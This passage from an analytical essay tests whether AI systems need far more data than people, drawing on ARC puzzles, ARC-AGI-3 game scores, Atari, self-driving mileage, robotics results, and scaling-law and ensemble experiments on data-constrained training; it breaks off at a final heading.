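A recent experiment answers part of the objection. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had eight language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba play games of the same type. The models, which write out their reasoning before they act, read a text description of coloured objects and their positions and had to work out the rules through in-context learning. Most took about as many steps as people to first win a level, and all but one matched the human pattern more closely than EMPA did. Reinforcement-learning agents that started from scratch needed orders of magnitude more experience.

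The models still solved fewer levels than people did, between 11% and 65%, compared with 75% for people and 64% for EMPA. Some also repeated their first winning route even after they had described a shorter one. The models' instructions included general hints about games of this kind, and Botos and colleagues could not control for what the models had learned in pretraining, which may have included similar games. But the result shows that a neural network can acquire a useful prior for new games without anyone programming it in, though this took pretraining on far more text than any person reads.

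### Where the reply falls short

Evolution and earlier experience are a convincing explanation for people's advantage in comparisons like the one on Frostbite, where the network started from scratch, but a weaker one for skills that did not exist while humans were evolving. According to *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, a summary of Patel's November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, Sutskever thinks evolution can explain vision and movement but not how quickly people learn mathematics, programming or driving. Another summary, *Ilya Sutskever: From the Age of Scaling to the Age of Research*, reports that he takes this as a sign that people have a better learning algorithm.

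Of his examples, programming is better than driving, which depends heavily on vision and movement, or mathematics, which takes most people years of lessons. It works particularly well for someone who already programs, because much of what they know carries over to a new language, and a pretrained model has also had a great deal of relevant experience. Patel argues that even if pretraining only gives models the equivalent of what evolution gave people, that doesn't explain why models need so much additional data for each further skill. An educated person, he writes, doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. This comparison is only an illustration, since models can also pick up some new notations from a prompt, but researchers can measure how many examples a pretrained model needs for a new skill.

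## How many examples a new skill takes

A fair way to test Patel's complaint is to give an educated person and a pretrained model the same unfamiliar task and count how many examples each needs, since both have already learned a great deal. As of late 2026, the best models need about as little experience as people do on abstract puzzles and small games. The gap between models and people still looks large in driving and robotics, though its size is less certain than the usual figures suggest.

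### Intelligence as efficient learning

Much of this testing goes back to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its various weights, his measure for a single task is

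$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

and a system's intelligence is the average over a wide range of tasks. Experience is the information the system gets about a task while learning it, and priors are the relevant knowledge it had beforehand. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met.

Because priors are in the denominator, a model gets less credit for learning from two examples if it has already seen a million similar ones. Nobody can measure how much relevant knowledge a model has taken from trillions of tokens, so Chollet tried to hold priors constant instead. He designed puzzles that require only ideas practically everyone has, such as objects and simple geometry. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, doubts that efficient learning is all there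 is to intelligence but accepts it as one sign of intelligence, which is enough for the data-hunger argument.

### A rule from two examples

Chollet made the 1,000 puzzles in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) by hand, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The invented puzzle below is much smaller and uses numbers for colours, with 0 as the background.

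```
             Input        Output

Example 1    0 3 0 0      0 0 3 0
             0 3 0 0      0 0 3 0
             0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0

Example 2    5 0 0 0      0 0 0 5
             5 5 0 0      0 0 5 5
             0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0

Test         0 0 0 2      ?
             0 7 0 2
             0 7 7 0
```

Example 1 fits at least two rules: move everything one column to the right, or flip the grid from left to right. Example 2 rules out the move, because the 5 in the top row ends up three columns away. Flipping the test grid gives 2 0 0 0 in the top row, 2 0 7 0 in the middle and 0 7 7 0 at the bottom.

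A language model that solves this puzzle from the same numbers uses in-context learning. Its parameters stay fixed, so the model doesn't keep the skill once the prompt is gone. As it processes the grids, a mechanism called attention combines information from different parts of the prompt, layer by layer, until the network's internal state encodes something that works as the rule.

In-context learning already answers part of Patel's complaint. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once. Patel is describing skills that developers train into the model's parameters. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he writes that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning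 has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. So a model may need far more examples to learn a skill that doesn't fit into a prompt than one that does.

### From 3% to 95%

ARC was difficult for machines for years. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, puts scores below 20% until 2024. More pretraining did not help much. As late as March 2026, language models that answered without first working through the problem still did badly, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). (Chollet co-founded the organisation, which runs the tests.)

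Two techniques changed this in 2024. Test-time training, which briefly trains the network on the puzzle it is solving, reached 53.5% that year. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the originals.

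OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, and OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 95.0% for Astra. The number of examples per puzzle stayed small, so the rise looks like a large gain in data efficiency.

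The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that practice on similar puzzles explains some of it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and then train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this yields millions of puzzles, perhaps enough to cover most of the kinds in the test. The foundation found a clue in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle, which included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

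A model with that much practice may need only two examples of the new puzzle, but it has seen far more such puzzles than a person has. A correct grid also doesn't show how well the model has learned the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore examines whether models that solve an ARC puzzle can apply the same rule to closely related problems.

### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make practice less useful. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no letters, keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go", so people cannot use the learned cues that helped them so much in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

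The score for a level compares the number of actions the system took, *a*, with the number a fairly good human player took, *h*:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

The human figure is the upper median number of actions among the people who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and the official test stops it at that point. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that completes only the first three and takes twice the human number of actions on each scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%.

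Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much experience of a new game a system needs, which is close to data efficiency as defined here, but not how much computation it uses to learn from that experience.

| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
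|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The two September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ because the tests used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter also preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long.

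Memory had made a large difference before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from long games. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that OpenAI's two models should be compared by their scores of 62.7% and 7.8%, since both come from the Standard harness. That is right for measuring progress. For comparing Astra with people, its 99.9% score with extra memory is at least as fair, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The extra memory gives Astra no additional experience of the game.

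When a harness contains strategies written by people, the improvement comes from those people and may not carry over to other games. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. It now reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game functions. Astra's notes partly show how it does this, since it recorded objects, positions, rules and plans in a compact shorthand that it made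 up as it played.

The human standard is also stricter than "humans can solve 100%" suggests, because a score of 100% requires a player to match a fairly good human on practically every level. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimates from the official game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. If that is right, Astra beat the average tester even with the Standard harness, since it scored 62.7% on a harder, private set.

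Another objection is that Astra uses a lot of computation. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the private set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra gets as much from each move as a person does, but at a much higher price. With the reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, but that run cost more than the 99.9% run.

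The hardest objection to assess is still that Astra may have practised on similar games. The private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones, and the foundation checked new games for similarity by testing whether one short program could solve two of them. This makes it hard to memorise solutions, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format. Outsiders do not know how much of Astra's training was of this kind. Astra's result is not isolated, though, because openly available models also took about as many steps as people to win a first level in the experiment by Botos and colleagues described in section 5.

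For small games with fixed rules, premise 1 of the data-hunger argument no longer holds if people and machines are both allowed to use what they already know. ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike most of the world, have closed goals and predictable mechanics, and says it is not calling Astra AGI.

### StarCraft and Atari from scratch

The best-known examples of data hunger in games come from systems that started with little general knowledge. Bouchard's ratio of more than 2,500 for AlphaStar assumes 60,000 years of self-play. The LessWrong post gives 13,300 years, after training on roughly 18 years of human games, which would reduce the ratio to about 580. That gap is still huge, but AlphaStar had no general knowledge to draw on and learned from the outcomes of games it actually played.

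A system can learn much more from each move by building a model of the game. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, uses this approach on the Atari games that DQN took hundreds of hours to learn. The Atari 100k test limits it to 100,000 actions of four frames each, which is just under two hours of play at 60 frames a second.

EfficientZero V2 learns to predict the next state and reward that will follow from a possible action in the current state of the game. Before it moves, it samples several actions, uses these predictions to estimate where each would lead, and devotes most of its search to the promising ones. It then trains itself to choose the best action directly next time. Later it repeats the search on recordings of its old games with its improved model, so it keeps learning from the same two hours of play.

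The system needs real play only to learn how the game responds, and it can look for a good strategy by simulating moves. If it simulated 50 moves for every real one, 100,000 real moves would give it 5 million more to learn from. It can also make mistakes in simulation without ending the real game or using up any of the two hours.

On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human baseline, EfficientZero V2 has an average score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The median is the better guide because a few games at which machines excel can raise the average a lot. A median of 1.29 means the system beat the human baseline on at least half of the games after about two hours of play.

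It still does badly on some games where the player must do many things right before scoring. Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge are the classic examples. A model of the game cannot predict a reward that the system has never come across, so the system has no reward to aim for when it imagines future play. People guess that a key is worth fetching before they've earned any points. Another DeepMind system, Agent57, beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, helped by an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, but it was not limited to two hours of play.

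Byrnes objects that imagined games should still count. Even if AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, had needed only 100 of its 40 million training games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, he writes, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. A person who plays chess in their head is also paying little attention to the world, so for people imagination replaces some experience instead of adding to it.

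This is a good objection to treating EfficientZero V2 as a human-like learner, and it keeps the diagnostic version of the data-hunger argument viable. It doesn't count against using such methods where real data is scarce, because imagined games need no human players or recordings. Another commenter suggested that the brain might run simulations unconsciously and very fast. Byrnes found that implausible, but neither offered evidence in the exchange.

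### Learning to drive

Patel claims that the self-driving companies Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. Fleet mileage provides a rough check. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles using its supervised self-driving software. The table assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour and 16 waking hours a day.

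| | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Patel's range fits Tesla but not Waymo, unless one adds the billions of miles Waymo's software has driven in simulation. Mileage is also an imperfect measure of the practice needed to learn, because the cars could already drive when they covered most of these miles, and some of that distance was probably routine travel that taught the software little. The standards differ too, since a teenager is still a beginner after 20 hours, while a driverless car has to be safe enough to carry passengers through a city.

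The LessWrong post offers another reason for the gap, which is that a car's computer can hold only a small network. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The post puts the human brain at some 150 trillion connections, almost 5,000 times as many. The scaling law shows why size could matter so much. To reach a target loss *L*, the amount of data *D* has to satisfy

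$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}=L-E-\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

If the number of parameters *N* is small, the last term is large and leaves little on the right-hand side, so *D* has to be very large. If nothing is left, no amount of data is enough. Patel's calculation that an infinitely large model would save only a factor of ten does not rule this out, because he started from a model whose size was in balance with its data. A network that is too small for its task could gain much more from growing. But the argument assumes that driving software follows a law of this form, which the post does not show.

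Byrnes accepts that comparing driving lessons with fleet mileage is unfair, but says no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after a virtual childhood. In reply, the post's author guessed that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware, would have perhaps a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

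If that means two years without a break, even the optimistic guess allows the machine about 17,500 hours of driving practice, nearly 900 times a teenage learner's 20. The author also agrees with Byrnes that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning models of the world that carry over to new situations, but expects them to resemble existing methods. Nobody has built such a system, so the disagreement is a matter of judgement.

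### New tasks for robots

Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one. The person only has to learn the controls, because they already know what a cup is and how to pick it up. A robot model trained mainly on demonstrations also has to learn much of that from the recordings.

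A general model that has already learned about objects from text and images might need fewer demonstrations, or none. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and says it is much better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even in tasks it was not explicitly trained for. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 39.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 29.8%.

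The announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, adds that Fable 5.2 did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. If its training contained nothing similar, it needed no demonstrations for some of these tasks, while specialised systems learn from many. But a model without "explicit" training on a task may still have practised closely related ones, as with the ARC puzzles. Simulated robots also avoid many difficulties of real ones, such as slipping objects and worn joints. Anthropic also showed video of Fable 5.2 operating real robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube, but a video of successes does not show how often it failed.

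Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Factory results are better evidence than simulations that a robot model can do useful work, but a success rate alone does not show how many examples of sorting the model needed. A new worker usually needs a few. To compare the two, researchers would have to give a pretrained robot model a task it had never practised and record its success rate after one, ten and a hundred demonstrations.

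## Using more computation to need less data

A developer who can't get more data can use more computation instead, by training a bigger model, going through the same data many times, or training several models and averaging their predictions. Computation is easier to get than data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining quadruples every year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3%. In experiments, such methods have cut the amount of text a model needs by a factor of roughly 5 to 20. This reduction is valuable to a developer who is short of data, but it is small compared with an exposure ratio of tens or hundreds of thousands.

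### How much data a bigger model saves

The Chinchilla law gives a limit for what size alone can do. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to the final losses of their training runs:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The loss *L* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.47 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%. In the published fit, *E*, the unpredictability of the text itself, is 1.69, the size term has *A* = 406.4 and *α* = 0.34, and the data term has *B* = 410.7 and *β* = 0.28. The exponents determine how fast the two terms shrink, so doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2<sup>−0.28</sup>, or 0.82.

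To find out how much data a bigger model saves, start with a compute-optimal model, one whose size and data give the lowest loss for the computation spent. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, 1% more parameters means 1% less data. At the best split, a small shift in either direction leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

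The size term is therefore *β*/*α* times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be 1 + *β*/*α* times as large before its loss rises to that of the original model. Because the data term is proportional to *D* to the power of −*β*, the amount of data falls by a factor of

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}=\left(1+\frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28}\approx 8.5$$

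If the model is *k* times larger instead of infinitely large, part of the size term remains, and the factor is

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1-k^{-\alpha}\right)\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a model 20 times larger, this comes to about 4.5. The table works through an example with the published constants.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 44 billion | 0.354 | 0.430 | 2.474 |
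| 20 billion | 9.7 billion | 0.128 | 0.656 | 2.474 |
| Infinitely many | 5.2 billion | 0 | 0.784 | 2.474 |

The model with 20 billion parameters needs 4.5 times less data than the smallest one but takes 4.4 times as much computation to train.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this limit, which he rounds to ten, to argue against the idea that people need little data because their brains are so large. He estimates that the brain has 100 trillion connections, 20 times the number of parameters in the most advanced models. If one connection is equivalent to one parameter, a model as large as the brain would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 4.5. No increase in size could reduce it by a factor of a thousand. With a thousandth of the data in the table's first row, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 4.66 and would give the correct token a typical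 probability of about 1%.

Patel adds that different constants would not change the nature of this result, and he is right for the exponents that researchers have measured. The table's first row gives 44 tokens per parameter, while developers usually take a ratio of about 20 from the same paper, which suggests a problem with the published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published numbers. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. With the corrected exponents, the saving from infinite size is about sevenfold. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the law to a different text collection with both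 exponents set equal and got 0.353, which also implies a saving of about sevenfold. The saving would reach a thousandfold only if both exponents were about 0.1.

How much data a larger model can save depends more on the initial ratio of training data to model size than on the formula's exact exponents. Developers often train small models on far more text than the best balance between size and data requires, because small models cost less to run. If a model with 1 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens, its small size causes most of its avoidable loss, and by the same formula an infinitely large model could match it with about 80 times less data. But Patel's figures for the most advanced models are close to the usual balance. A model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens has 20 tokens per parameter, so even an infinitely large model would need at most about ten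 times less data to match it.

The law also assumes that model size and data affect the loss separately. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the two interact, and this formula mostly predicts better. On one large set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to bigger models was about a third of the Chinchilla law's. The factor of 8.5 is therefore less certain than the algebra implies, although these results don't suggest that the true figure is in the thousands.

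### Reading the same text again

A more serious restriction is that the law describes models trained with one recipe, on text they saw only once. A better recipe changes the constants. If it lowers *B* by a third and leaves *β* at 0.28, a model of the same size needs about a quarter as much data to reach the same data term.

The simplest way to need less text is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes, after which its value declines. A developer with a quarter of the text can therefore get nearly the same result by training on it four times, which takes about as much computation as training on the full amount once.

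With many more epochs, the model starts to overfit. It learns incidental details of the training text, such as the exact wording of a particular page, and its predictions of new text get worse. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and found that its loss fell at first, then rose as the number of epochs increased. Muennighoff and colleagues' earlier formula for repeated data doesn't allow for such a rise, and they excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it.

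Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting. A model that goes through *U* different tokens for *R* epochs reads *UR* tokens in all. Their law takes the Chinchilla loss for that many tokens, *L*(*N*, *UR*), and adds the penalty:

$$L(N,UR)+\frac{P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\,N^{\kappa}}{U^{\gamma\kappa}}$$

The penalty is zero for a single epoch. It grows with more epochs and a bigger model and shrinks with more text. According to Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, this law implies that the lowest loss for 100 million tokens comes at about 10¹⁸ operations, a modest amount. Beyond that, more computation would make the model worse. They attribute this to the training recipe, which kept the same settings for every model size and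 number of epochs.

### Stronger regularisation and several models

Kim and colleagues tried to find the lowest loss they could get from 200 million tokens if computation were unlimited. With standard settings, extra computation soon stopped helping. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They then increased the regularisation, which is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. Their main tool was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero, so the model keeps patterns that occur in thousands of documents but usually loses quirks found in only one. The best weight decay for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the 0.1 that most developers use.

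With this change, bigger models were better again. The loss followed

$$L=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

with *N* in billions. The exponent is three times the Chinchilla law's, so the benefit of extra size arrives quickly and then runs out. At 1.4 billion parameters, the model is already within 0.04 of the limit. This supports Patel's view of size, since the improvement came mostly from the better recipe that made larger models usable.

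Combining the predictions of several models, known as an ensemble, lowered the loss further. Kim and colleagues trained the models, in some cases five or more, on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of documents. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the estimated minimum for a single model of any size.

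Combining models' predictions can reduce the loss. Suppose one model gives the correct tokens in two predictions probabilities of 50% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 50%. Each model has an average loss of 1.50. If we average their probabilities, both tokens get 30%, and the loss falls to 1.20. Because the loss is logarithmic, confident mistakes increase it sharply, and averaging makes those mistakes less confident when the other model does not share them.

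Averaging models works only if they make different mistakes. If their errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average of *M* models has an error variance of σ²/*M*. Averaging two models removes half of this variance, four removes three quarters, and eight removes seven eighths. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, so an ensemble cannot supply information missing from the training text.

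Kim and colleagues also cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li about why the models differ. Often several clues point to the same answer. For example, a model might predict a missing "Paris" from a mention of France or of the Eiffel Tower. A single network tends to learn one clue and then gains little from learning the other. A network with a different random start may learn the other clue, and the ensemble can use both. In line with this theory, the members of the best large ensembles trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model. Each member overfits more, but the members learn different things and their errors largely cancel out.

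The table gives the results for 200 million tokens. The saving is the number of tokens the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss, divided by 200 million.

| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Estimated saving | Saving of the best models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

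The figure of 5.17 is an estimate for infinitely many infinitely large models. It comes from fitting curves to ensembles of increasing size and then fitting another curve to the limits of those curves, with only a few points for each. The measured saving of 3.75, from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, is more reliable. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings. They expect these to continue for larger datasets, though they call the curves behind this expectation noisy.

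An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, because every member has to process every token. But a single small model can be trained to keep much of the ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of the generated text and the original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

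### A second skill: mathematics

The same methods also helped a model that had already finished pretraining. Patel complains that even a pretrained model needs enormous amounts of data for each further skill, so this is a closer test of his argument than training from scratch. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2, Meta's 3-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text, then scored it on three sets of mathematics problems.

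| Training on mathematical text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
| The same, ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble beat the model trained on the whole collection, and Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving. That probably overstates the saving, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings. Repetition and smaller batches alone raised the score by five points with 4 billion tokens, and might also have helped with 73 billion. (A batch is the text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.)

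Even so, the result matters for the supply version of the data-hunger argument, because good data for a particular skill is often much scarcer than general text. The result is also based on scores on problems rather than loss. But 4 billion tokens is about 20 times as much language as Patel assumes a person gets in childhood.

### The Slowrun

In February 2026, the research group Q Labs started an open contest for training methods that need less data. Contestants train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, with almost no limit on training time, and the lowest loss on new text wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) lists the early records. The first entry was a single model with 2.7 billion parameters and 16 times the usual weight decay. It trained for 47 minutes on eight processors, for about $12, and reached a loss of 3.402. Averaging eight such models lowered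 the loss to 3.264. By 7 March the record was 3.126, after changes to the network, longer training, and a method in which each new model learns partly from the previous model's predictions.

On 19 March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had learned as much from 100 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from 1 billion. Its networks also passed each token through some of their layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

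In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised the saving to 12.9 in *q0*. Training a new network from scratch for each member of an ensemble is wasteful, so they took many members from each training run. They periodically increased the size of the training steps to move the network away from its current solution, then reduced the step size until the network settled into a new one. They saved a copy each time, and each copy also learned from the predictions of the copy before it. They used a small set of held-out text to set how much weight each copy got in the final average. The largest version made 960 passes through the text, spread over five runs.

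A model can learn from an earlier copy trained on the same text, because the text shows only which token came next, while the copy also gives probabilities for all the others. If the next word is "sofa", the copy may give "couch" nearly as high a probability and "carburettor" a much lower one. When Mandal and colleagues removed this use of an earlier copy from a 256-epoch run, the loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028, undoing more than half of the improvement over an ordinary ensemble.

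The saving depends on what one compares it with. Q Labs uses a curve of losses from ordinary small models trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens:

| Training tokens | Reference loss |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.732 |
| 400 million | 3.367 |
| 1 billion | 3.046 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.003 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.967 |

The best result of Mandal and colleagues, a loss of 2.987, falls between the last two rows. The reference models would need 1.287 billion tokens to reach it, or 12.9 times as much data. By the same curve, the contest's first entry already needed almost four times less data than the reference models. These models are a weak baseline at 100 million tokens because they made none of the adjustments that suit a small dataset. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a recipe already tuned for repeated data, so their factor of 5.17 and the Slowrun's 12.9 do not measure the same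 thing.

Mandal and colleagues also tested their models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Measured by average accuracy, the data saving was 16-fold. This figure is only approximate because the reference scores rise slowly with more data, so a difference of one percentage point in accuracy would change it to about 13 or 19. Still, the tests show that the lower loss brought some improvement in the models' abilities.

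### When another model is worth training

The early Slowrun records came from trial and error. In October 2026, Baron and colleagues published rules for dividing a given amount of computation between making the model bigger, training for more epochs and training more models. They first ran many small experiments, which showed that the best weight decay rises with the model's size and the number of epochs and falls as the amount of text grows. Doubling the number of epochs calls for about 58% more weight decay.

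They then added a term for ensembles to the law with the overfitting penalty and tested its predictions with up to 12 times the computation of the experiments used to fit it. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same computation and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. If their test text is about as hard to predict as the Slowrun's, these losses correspond to reducing the data needed by a factor of roughly four for the old recipe and six for the new one.

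According to their rule of thumb, training a second model becomes worthwhile at about

$$C=1.4\times10^{4}\times U^{1.9}$$

operations. For 100 million tokens, that is 2.2 × 10¹⁹. A single pass through the same text with a compute-optimal model, at 20 tokens per parameter, takes only 3 × 10¹⁵, over 7,000 times less. If a developer's computation quadrupled every year and its text did not grow at all, it would take more than six years to get from one to the other. Larger models and repeated text pay off much sooner than ensembles, but the rule helps explain why a company with plenty of text has had little reason to train this way.

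All of these experiments are small. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 3 billion tokens, a five-thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1. It improved on earlier results by adjusting the batch size and dividing the text into different passages in each epoch. According to the paper, its conclusions may change for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

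### Filling in gaps instead of predicting the next word

Another way to get more from repeated text is to change the training task. Diffusion language models learn to restore text in which a random share of the tokens is hidden. Each epoch hides different tokens, so the model has to make different predictions from the same paragraph, which should delay overfitting. The BabyLM results fit this idea. The two winning designs that learned wholly or partly by filling in hidden words scored far higher on grammar than GPT-2 after training on 100 million words, although they differed from it in other ways too.

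Where text is plentiful, diffusion models do not have this advantage. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula to them and found exponents similar to those of ordinary models. For a given amount of computation, the best diffusion model was smaller than the Chinchilla law recommends and trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data. Because the exponents are similar, an infinitely large diffusion model would save about as little data as an infinitely large ordinary model. Any larger saving would have to come from repeating data, which this version of the formula does not cover.

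### Data efficiency is not computing efficiency

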